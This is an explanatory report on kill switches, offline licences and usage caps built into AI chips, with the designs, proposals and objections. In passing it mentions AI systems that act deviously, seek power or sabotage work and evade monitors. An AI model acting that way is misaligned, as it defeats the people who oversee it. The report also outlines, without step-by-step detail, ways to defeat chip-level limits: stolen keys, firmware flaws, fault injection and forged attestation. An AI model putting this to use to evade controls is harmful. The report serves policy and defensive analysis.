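# Objections to kill switches and usage caps on AI chips

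## What kill switches and usage caps on AI chips are meant to do

A kill switch on an AI chip disables the chip, or slows it to near uselessness, either on command or when a permission to run lapses. A usage cap limits how much or how fast the chip may compute, or how many other chips it may exchange data with at high speed. The chip itself enforces both of these chip-level limits, so they stay with the hardware and bind whoever owns it. Many of the components already exist in commercial products, but limits that would hold against a determined owner do not.

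### Chips, training runs and firmware

An AI chip is a processor built or sold for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from chips for drawing computer graphics. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent (one in 400,000) of all chips produced as of 2023. Proponents of kill switches and usage caps cite this figure because a rule limited to these chips would not affect phones, cars or washing machines.

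Engineers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a well-run training job. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip about 7,900 years, or 100,000 chips about 29 days. O'Gara and colleagues report that frontier training typically uses more than 100,000 H100s, and that the computation in the largest runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade.

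The chips in such a run continually pass intermediate results to one another over links called the interconnect. A slow interconnect leaves expensive processors idle, which is why there is interest in capping communication between chips as well as computation.

Firmware is the low-level software stored on a chip or board that starts it and controls its functions. Signed firmware carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, and a chip that requires this signature will load only firmware that has it. Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it is running. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the H100 already has keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up check on signed firmware, and attestation reports that another processor can verify.

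Manufacturers mostly designed these features to protect a chip's user from outsiders. A chip-level limit has to work against the user, who has the chip on site and may also have a laboratory. Much of the later argument depends on this difference.

### Reporting, restricting and disabling

Public debate runs together three things that do quite different amounts to the owner of a chip.

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is but does not stop it from working. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a version in which a server at a known place sends the chip a short message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The check can show that a chip is outside a given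 country without revealing which building it is in or what work it is doing.

Usage caps let owners run their chips, but not in every way the hardware would allow. One kind sets a maximum number of FLOP. Another lets a chip exchange data at full speed with an approved group of chips but only slowly with any others, so that a buyer can run a modest cluster but not a giant one. Proponents hope that a university simulating the climate on a few dozen chips would never notice such limits.

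A kill switch disables a chip. The version with the most support uses an offline licence, a signed permission loaded onto the chip that lets it run for a set time or amount of computation without a live connection. In a design from RAND, the American research organisation, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its computational performance.

These mechanisms overlap. CNAS describes a licence that the chip uses up as it computes, which acts as a usage cap until it runs out and then as a kill switch. A location check can also trigger a shutdown, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export control. The mechanisms therefore differ in their effect on the owner rather than in their circuitry. That difference still matters a good deal for the objections, because an attacker who captures a kill switch can stop a data centre, while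 one who corrupts a location check can misreport where chips are.

The proposals also differ in how close engineers are to building them. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms on this basis, rating software-based location checks as near-term, hardware off-switches as still requiring research, and chip-level restrictions on networking as speculative.

The phrase "kill switch" also has a second meaning, which adds to the confusion. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the companies that operate the systems would have to keep a means of shutting them down. The article describes no required change to chips. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have cleared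 for inclusion in the annual defence bill, does concern hardware, but one of its backers, Senator Elizabeth Warren, presents it as a reporting measure. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* quotes her as saying that an exported chip should be tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to".

### Three purposes

The most immediate purpose is to enforce export controls after a chip is sold. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but investigators may need years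 to expose one. A location check could have revealed that the chips had moved, but only a kill switch could have made them unusable when they reached China.

Proponents add that better enforcement would permit looser rules. If exporters could confine a chip to acceptable uses, governments might not need to ban its sale to whole countries. O'Gara and colleagues, however, think governments would need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls, and that a more likely benefit is keeping controls from spreading to more countries.

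A second purpose is to stop large training runs that no regulator has licensed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a minimal offline licence for this, deliverable as a firmware update, and estimates that some existing chips could support it within a year. The argument for installing switches early is that a new generation of hardware would take years, and a government might need to halt AI development sooner. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that an ordinary way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to develop bioweapons. A government that wanted to halt such work everywhere could use switches already in place.

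The third purpose is to make an international agreement verifiable. A state that suspects its rivals of secretly breaking a limit on AI development has reason to break it too. Trustworthy evidence of how rivals use their chips would weaken that motive. Chips are also easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising means of verifying what developers do.

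However, checking an agreement does not obviously require the power to switch chips off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. It sketches one scheme that combines special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres with a jointly verified centre for confidential computations. Neither component is a kill switch. The treaty argument is strongest for reporting, and it supports disabling chips only if states also want violations to stop automatically.

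How secure the lock must be also depends on its purpose. A limit meant to stop smuggling must hold even when the chip's owner is hostile and no inspector visits. Under a treaty with inspections, it may be enough for tampering to leave visible traces, the standard Ansari recommends by analogy with nuclear safeguards. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that the simplest control within a regulator's own territory is the data centre itself. A switch inside the chip adds least where the authorities can already enter the building and cut the power.

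### The proposals

When the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules in October 2023, it asked for technical ways to keep large numbers of chips from being used to train models "with capabilities of concern". It indicated that it might exempt chips that had such safeguards.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) called for an executive order to set up a working group, led by the federal standards institute NIST, to get such mechanisms into every export-controlled data-centre AI chip. The central component would be a hardened security module that stops a chip from operating unless it has valid firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. CNAS estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. It also wanted the Commerce Department to reward chipmakers with commitments about future access to export markets.

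A month later, nineteen authors from Cambridge, OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper called for these mechanisms to be investigated, not adopted. It considered caps on chip-to-chip networking, remote disabling, and a scheme in which several parties must each approve a large training run before it can start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. It called all of this "highly speculative" and said remote disabling may be warranted only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Readers who cite the paper as an endorsement of kill switches overstate its position.

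In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed two mechanisms in more concrete form. One is the offline licence with its fallback to 1 per cent. The other, Fixed Set, would confine high-speed communication to a group of chips authorised in advance. Ansari notes that the RAND researchers compared their licence to Intel On Demand, through which Intel unlocks hardware features for paying customers. Intel's product shows that firms can sell hardware on such terms, but it is little evidence of how well a licence would work against a state.

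The most ambitious work is on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (August 2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a design that puts a secure processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. They asked for research to begin as soon as possible.

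Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then commissioned a three-part series. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) made the general case and conceded that the scheme may look excessive for AI's current problems, since it is aimed at future ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covered the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covered the scheme's possible use in agreements between states.

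These proposals differ over who would control the restrictions, which matters at least as much as the hardware. In the CNAS design, the manufacturer or a regulator renews the licence. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the rules could change only if a quorum of authorised parties signed the change, and owners could fall back to a permanent baseline rule, such as a maximum cluster size, if later rules became too intrusive. The CNAS design is simpler to run, while the other is meant to be acceptable to countries that would never accept an American off-switch.

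### Laboratories and chipmakers

At the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara in September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for real-time kill switches in the layer that coordinates a cluster's chips, and for sensors in the silicon to detect abnormal activity. Safety "has to be built into the hardware", he said, according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. He complained that safety work is mostly in software and assumes that somebody can shut the system down, while "the models are really devious". Ho was worried about the AI system itself rather than smuggling, which concerns the export-control debate. An operator could install these safeguards for its own protection without giving any government access to them.

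A year later, the laboratories' practical work was still on software. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" and that Anthropic was focusing on whether AI monitors can detect sabotage. It presented the CNAS chip separately, as a proposed "ultimate kill switch".

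The chip industry has been hostile to these mechanisms. Nvidia has publicly refused to build kill switches into its products. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, has warned that the mechanisms in the pending legislation are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (17 November 2026). The association's members have a financial reason to object because they would bear the cost of the mandate, but their claim that the mechanisms are untested is hard to dispute. CNAS itself wrote in 2024 that existing technologies need hardening before anyone relies on them against an adversary.

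Critics of chip-level limits make four main objections:

1. Removal: an owner with physical possession of a chip can alter its firmware or hardware until the limit no longer works.
2. Substitution: a developer can get the same computation from chips that carry no limit, or use training methods that need less computation or less communication between chips.
3. Insecurity: a mechanism that can disable a chip gives attackers something to capture and foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere.
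4. Burden: the costs fall on people who had no intention of training anything dangerous, including academic researchers and the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

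## How a chip would be made to stop or slow down

An order to stop may not reach a smuggled chip, which could be in an unknown building, behind shielding and off the internet. Most kill-switch designs therefore make the chip stop by itself unless somebody with authority keeps renewing its permission to run. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep pressed for the train to run. The designs differ in how much of the chip depends on the permission and in how detailed the permission can be.

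### A licence delivered as a firmware update

The simplest design needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) bases it on a small licence file containing one chip's identity number, a number for the licence itself, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that keep a chip's circuits in step. The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use up in just under a week.

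The owner requests licences by sending the chips' identity numbers to the regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator can also ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for. If it approves the request, it signs each licence with a private key, and the signed file can be sent by any route. Petrie would not let chipmakers make the decision, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. He would let their existing servers distribute the files.

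When the chip starts up, and again whenever its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence and makes four checks:

1. The chip number in the licence matches its own.
2. The licence number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
3. The allowance is a sensible quantity, so not negative, for instance.
4. The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

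If the licence passes, the chip records its number as used, adds its allowance of cycles to a meter and runs normally, subtracting cycles as it uses them. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If there is none, it reports an error and does no computation until somebody supplies one. An owner in good standing can load several licences in advance and should rarely notice the scheme, although switching a chip off forfeits the rest of the licence in use.

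The design depends on three hardware features. The first is firmware verification, which stops the owner from loading firmware that has no licence check. The second is rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older, validly signed version from before licensing began. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only rise. The third is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and that the owner cannot rewrite. It holds the chip's identity number and the record of used licences, because an owner who could erase that record could reuse one licence indefinitely.

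Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists rollback protection as well as a check on signed firmware. Petrie infers that the chip has secure memory, because rollback protection needs somewhere safe to store a firmware version number, but does not know how much of that memory is free. There may be only tens or hundreds of unused bits, each of which can change once. With one bit used per licence, 100 bits would cover a five-year working life if each licence lasted about 18 days.

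The longer a licence lasts, the longer a refusal can take to have effect. If a regulator stopped issuing 18-day licences, the last chips could take 18 days to halt, or longer if owners had saved spare licences. Petrie suggests requiring attestation that a chip has used its old licences before it gets more. Shorter licences would let the regulator stop chips sooner, but owners would have to renew more often, and their work could stop if the regulator's office closed for a week.

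Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. This should be easier than the limit Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Chips already sold pose a different problem, since their owners would have to install an update that only restricts what the chips can do. Petrie suggests legally requiring owners to install it, voiding the warranties of those who refuse, and denying them favourable treatment in later export applications. These measures would probably persuade a large cloud company, but the threat of losing a warranty would not sway a smuggler, because smuggled chips have no warranty.

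The paper concedes that firmware alone is "not fully secure" against an owner who attacks the hardware, but argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

Under RAND's milder fallback, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. A chip capable of 10^15 FLOP a second would drop to 10^13, so 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones. That slowdown is enough to end a frontier training run, but an owner who is merely late in renewing would still have hardware that responds.

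O'Gara and colleagues point out that both the meter and the slowdown can take many forms. A meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, data sent to other chips, or electricity used. The slowdown could affect only one capability, such as memory transfers. Modern GPUs already track many of these quantities, so a licence scheme could start with existing counters. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a hostile owner. Chipmakers built the counters for debugging, and anyone who can use the firmware interfaces can access them.

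RAND's comparison with Intel On Demand is accurate about the mechanism, because Intel's customers pay to unlock features already built into its Xeon server processors. Byrne, in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*, likened this to BMW's proposal to install heated seats in every car and switch them on for those who paid, and expected readers to be outraged. But Intel's customers start with a working processor and buy extras, whereas customers under RAND's scheme would lose 99 per cent of the processor if a renewal failed.

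### Thousands of switches on one chip

A firmware licence relies on a single check, and an owner who defeats it can use the whole chip without restriction. A later paper by the same author, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of separate checks into future chips. Each is a small circuit, called a security block, that has its own meter and does part of the chip's essential work. One block might perform additions, and another might route data, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. A block without permission stops doing its job, and the chip's results come out wrong. To use the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits next to them.

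Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and adds the licence's allowance to its meter. It then subtracts one for each operation and stops at zero. The next request will carry a different nonce, so an old licence is useless and the chip does not need to remember which ones it has used. In the main version of the design, the chip stores only the public key, so it contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

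The blocks are small, at about 40,000 transistors each by the paper's estimate, and most of that circuitry checks signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room, because makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting such circuits against electrical interference and eavesdropping takes extra area, power and design effort. That doubt is reasonable, but blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5 per cent of the chip.

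The burden on the owner's operations may be a bigger problem. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and acknowledges that this could worry data centres that isolate their machines to prevent leaks. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10 kilobytes covers only about 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes at every renewal, and a site with 100,000 such chips would send 16 gigabytes. The paper recommends licences lasting for days, so that a broken connection does not stop work immediately. Longer licences do not help after a power cut, which resets every allowance in the building to zero, so the owner needs new licences before the chips can run again.

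The paper also concedes that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. The blocks are mainly meant to prevent a private group with about $1 billion from secretly unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The paper treats resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious goal.

### What a month of licences tells a regulator

Suppose a regulator issues 30-day licences for 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second, which is close to the peak speed of an H100. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds.

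- One chip at peak: 10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP
- 10,000 chips at peak: ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- 10,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation: ≈ 10^25 FLOP

Utilisation is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The last figure is close to a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. The regulator has therefore licensed roughly enough computation to train one model at that threshold. If the meters are accurate, the regulator also knows that the owner cannot have exceeded 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP during the month, whatever the chips were doing.

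That figure is an upper limit. A meter that counts clock cycles measures time rather than work, because a chip uses cycles at the same rate whether it is computing or waiting for data. The regulator therefore has to assume the 40 per cent. A meter that counted floating-point operations would make that assumption unnecessary by measuring the work directly.

Neither kind of meter shows whether the chips did one job or many. The same licences for 10^25 FLOP would cover a single training run, a hundred runs of 10^23 FLOP by a hundred university groups, or a month of answering customers' questions with no training. An owner can also spread one job over several months by saving a partly trained model and loading the next month's licences, so ten such months could add up to one run of 10^26 FLOP. The regulator can ask for the purpose on the application form, but then it has to rely on the applicant's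 honesty.

This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants usage caps to stop dangerous training without affecting other work. With licences alone, the regulator can prevent the single large run only by reducing total computation, which takes the same amount away from the hundred small runs. Petrie says the firmware design is meant to enable or disable chips rather than to provide fine-grained control.

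### Fixed Set and the size of a group

RAND's Fixed Set gives the regulator some of the missing information, because it limits how many chips can exchange data at full speed. Chips in an authorised group, called a pod, would have only slow links to chips outside it. Ansari traces one proposed limit on those links, less than 1 gigabyte a second, to the Commerce Department's request for comment. The fast links on an H100 carry 900 gigabytes a second. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 200 gigabytes. Moving it would take about a fifth of a second over the H100's fast links and more than three minutes under the proposed limit, and conventional training repeats exchanges on that scale many thousands of times.

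If the 10,000 chips in the example were divided into ten pods of 1,000, each pod could do about 10^24 FLOP in a month at 40 per cent utilisation. The regulator would then have a limit on the size of a single job run in a month, as well as on the total. The limit holds only if the slow links between pods stop them from working together on one job, and training methods that exchange data less often make that doubtful.

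Each chip in the pod would test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or additional chips, and disable itself if it found any. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser version, the adjustable cap. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, verify the identities of other chips before exchanging data, and connect to no more than a permitted number of them. A regulator could raise or lower that number later. This would suit a growing company better than a fixed pod, but it would also give people a reason to forge the instruction that changes the limit.

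It is unclear which component should enforce either version. Cluster-management software can map how all the chips are connected, but the owner runs it. A network card or switch is harder to alter but detects only the devices attached to it. A possible solution is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and give the decryption keys only to approved partners. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its connection to the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues think the H100's faster chip-to-chip links would probably need their own circuits.

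Maintenance is also a problem, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and nobody has settled how to securely replace one in a pod whose membership is supposed to be fixed. The right pod size and the right speed for connections outside the pod are open questions. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what speed would prevent frontier training but still permit legitimate high-performance computing.

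### A second processor that checks the rules

FlexHEG is the most general of the designs. Petrie and Aarne call the secure processor inside its enclosure the "guarantee processor". They would prefer to build it into the network card, partly because firms other than the chip's designer can make network cards. The processor's design would be public, and outside experts could compare it with scans of randomly selected devices.

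The guarantee processor receives the rules currently in force, signed by enough of the authorised parties, and information about the job. Depending on the rule, it might count operations or check which chips are exchanging data. It might also require the developer to declare each step of the computation, and then repeat a random sample of the steps to see whether the results match. If a job breaks a rule, the processor can block it without harming the chip. An owner could try to avoid a stricter rule by never installing it, so Petrie and Aarne propose that each offline licence specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run.

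Where no inspector would come to see whether the enclosure had been broken into, the device would have to make itself unusable before an intruder could disable the checks. Petrie and Aarne consider capacitors that send a damaging surge through the chip, one-time switches that permanently scramble its configuration, and a small charge of nanothermite, which burns at a very high temperature.

Their method for counting FLOP across a cluster is meant to determine whether the chips did one job or many, which licences do not show. Each guarantee processor keeps a separate tally for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds. When one chip sends data to another, it also sends its tallies, and the recipient keeps the higher figure for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With one running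 total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, whereas separate tallies give the correct total of 3,000.

In the example of 10,000 chips, a single job would gradually combine all the tallies into a total near 10^25 FLOP, while a hundred unconnected jobs would each stay near 10^23. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this bookkeeping would take only 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million chips, which ordinarily exchange gigabytes.

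The obvious way to cheat is to take a half-trained model out of the cluster and bring it back as if it were new data with no history. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require either an auditor to vouch for incoming data or a long delay before the chips could use it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per job and a three-month delay, they calculate that a run of 10^27 FLOP assembled in stages would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of data could enter freely, but an honest researcher with a large new dataset would also have to find an auditor or wait.

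Encryption uses computing power, and the amount depends on where the guarantee processor sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5 per cent of an H100's computing power, compared with 3 per cent for the fast chip-to-chip links and 11 per cent for memory. They suggest that owners might tolerate an overall cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent ordinarily and 5 per cent under regulation, which is another argument for putting the processor on the network card.

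The enclosure may be harder to get right than the processor. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip without leaving openings for an attacker's tools, and a technician cannot simply open it when a component fails. Petrie and Aarne accept that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They also point out that the permanent baseline rule, which would reassure owners, would prevent anyone from fixing a security hole in the baseline software without the owners' cooperation.

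### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari grades each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or production systems exist. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear way to build them. Ansari based the grades on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

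| Design | What exists | What is still on paper | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence in firmware | Signed firmware, rollback protection and usage counters on the H100 | The licence check, a secured meter and a regulator's issuing system | Near-term using commercial security features; requires R&D against a state |
| Embedded off-switches | Compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers | An AI chip containing the blocks | Requires R&D |
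| Fixed Set | Fast links within groups of chips | An enforced limit on links outside the group | Speculative |
| FlexHEG | Secure enclosures for small security processors, programmable network cards and a prototype that measures power use | An enclosure for an AI chip, automatic rule-checking and the combined system | Requires R&D |

Petrie's estimate that firmware licensing could be ready within a year is compatible with the grades, because the protection a licence needs depends on who might attack it. Existing security features could support a licence for a company that intends to comply or would attack only the software. Preventing a state from removing the licence from chips in its own laboratories would require protection that nobody has yet built into an AI chip. Ansari therefore suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee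 processors for verification between countries.

Working hardware would also take years to make up most of the computing power in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the older generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin active work. If they began in October 2026, chips with flexHEG built in would displace unrestricted chips from frontier work between mid-2030 and autumn 2034. Retrofitting existing machines could be quicker, at two to four years if the parts prove easy to integrate. Writing in April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres then being planned.

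## Removing the limit by altering firmware or hardware

Critics argue that anyone who holds an AI chip can eventually remove any limit built into it. The owner keeps the chip for years and can spend that time trying. An owner with 10,000 identical chips can ruin a hundred of them while learning how the limit works. The designer has to finish the limit before the first chip is sold, without knowing what tools attackers will have five years later.

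Proponents accept much of this. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", and O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against tampering as an open problem.

People disagree about how much an attacker would gain by removing the limit. Frontier training needs so many chips that unlocking one in a laboratory gains the attacker almost nothing. The objection is strong if the attacker can then cheaply unlock all the others the same way.

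How an attacker might remove the limit depends on who the attacker is. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid fees or reporting duties to look mostly for faults in firmware. A well-funded private group in a permissive country could also attack selected chips with equipment sold on the open market, and a state could use specialised semiconductor laboratories to edit a chip's circuits. CNAS distinguishes attackers who must hide their work from those who can act openly. A government that no longer claims to comply can send thousands of chips to a workshop, which would be difficult for a firm that expects inspectors.

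### Kinds of attack and what a manufacturer can repair

Attacks on a chip-level limit fall into five broad kinds. Some exploit mistakes that the manufacturer can correct after delivering the chips, while others exploit the hardware itself.

| Kind of attack | What it threatens | Repair after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing keys | The licence check and the check on signed firmware | Possible if firmware holds the matching public key, but not if the key is part of the circuit |
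| Flaws in start-up code and other firmware | Any meter or restriction that firmware enforces | Usually possible by update, except in code that nobody can rewrite |
| Disturbing the chip while it runs | The moment at which the chip checks a licence or reads its meter | Partial: an update can add repeated checks but not new sensors |
| Physical alteration | Meters, wiring, separate security components and enclosures | Future chips only |
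| False reports of identity | Attestation, location checks and groups of approved chips | Possible for firmware flaws; the manufacturer can also reject keys it knows to have leaked |

An attacker may be able to steal a key without touching a chip. Anyone with the regulator's private key could issue licences that every chip would accept as genuine. The chipmaker's key is just as sensitive, because it can make altered firmware look official. Petrie points out that an attacker might get an employee to plant a back door instead of stealing the key. He suggests requiring several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence.

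If someone stole the regulator's private key, an update could replace the matching public key in Petrie's firmware design, but not in the design from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, where the key is wired into the circuits. That paper proposes using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips came in 20 equal batches, one stolen key would permanently unlock 50,000 of them, enough for half of a 100,000-chip cluster.

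Flaws in firmware are easier to repair than flaws in hardware, at least in principle. When a chip starts, each program checks the next one before handing over control, so a mistake in the first program undermines everything after it. Manufacturers often store that first program in memory that nobody can rewrite. This stops the owner from altering it, but it also stops the manufacturer from correcting mistakes in it.

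Later programs can receive updates, but an owner who wants to evade the limit has no reason to install them. Petrie notes that a single flawed release, once signed, could remain usable indefinitely on chips that never received the correction. The security module in the CNAS design should force the correction onto chips that are still locked. It would not affect a chip whose check an attacker has already removed, because that chip no longer needs the regulator's permission.

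Attackers can also disturb a chip, for instance through its power supply, so that it makes an error during a security check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that this is unreliable even against one security block and would be far harder against thousands. If an attacker had to defeat 1,000 blocks, with only one attempt at each and a 99 per cent chance of success each time, the chance of defeating them all would be about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that the blocks fail independently, which they would not if they all shared a design flaw. The paper therefore recommends several kinds of block on each chip, including some that do not rely on cryptography. It also recommends checking the layout for any route through the chip that no block guards, because a later update could not close it.

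Physical alteration includes tampering with the meter so that it undercounts. Petrie would compare readings from several meters and cancel the rest of the licence if they disagreed. Editing the circuits is harder, because the smallest features on advanced AI chips are too fine for the most common editing tools to resolve. Ansari thinks a state laboratory could still edit individual chips, but that editing thousands would be economically implausible even for a state.

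He regards interference during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from states, because one change could appear in every chip in a production run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of them with the intended design. That would help, but *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection and argues for several layers of defence. Smugglers and ordinary data-centre owners lack the access needed for such interference.

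### False reports from genuine chips

The simplest way to falsify a chip's report is to duplicate another chip's identity. If an owner could give a thousand chips the same identity number, one licence would cover them all. Attestation is meant to be harder to fake than an identity number.

Recent research has weakened confidence in attestation. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat attestation on current Intel and AMD processors. The same was true of Nvidia GPUs, because Nvidia's system relies on those processors. SecurityWeek reported that both Intel and AMD considered physical attacks outside what their products are meant to resist. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a way to forge attestation reports on AMD server chips without physical access, and AMD issued firmware updates,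 according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

The vendors' position is reasonable for the product they sell. A bank that rents part of a cloud server mainly worries about malicious software and other customers, and can expect the cloud company to guard the building. With a smuggled chip, the attacker controls the building, a situation that Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) excludes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no mitigations either, that the researchers' suggested software defences would probably be expensive, and that there was no evidence of the attack being used outside research.

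Forging a report does not by itself unlock a chip, because an offline licence would still run out. But if a regulator uses attestation to decide which chips get more licences, an owner could forge a report to hide a skipped update or a stockpile of old licences. Fixed Set is more vulnerable to forgery, because chips in an approved group have to recognise one another. A treaty that relies on chips' reports about their own work would be even more vulnerable.

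A genuine report may also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. The protocol they studied checks whether a server's software is intact but not where the server is. An attacker could silently divert a connection from the machine that passed the check to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. A regulator might face a similar problem if a compliant chip in a permitted data centre supplied the report for a chip somewhere else.

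The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, still thinks the underlying technology is worth pursuing. Its *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* defends trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor whose contents can be checked through attestation, against the charge that they have too many problems for use in a treaty. The evidence fits a qualified version of that defence. Attestation is useful when someone other than the owner also controls access to the machine, but much weaker as the only source of information about a chip in an unknown building.

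### The repair trade in China

Physical work on Nvidia's chips is already a business in China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies specialised in repairing Nvidia AI chips that the United States had barred from the country. One company in Shenzhen said it was repairing up to 500 a month. A repair typically cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800). Chinese workshops also rebuild Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards by moving the processor to a new board with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount.

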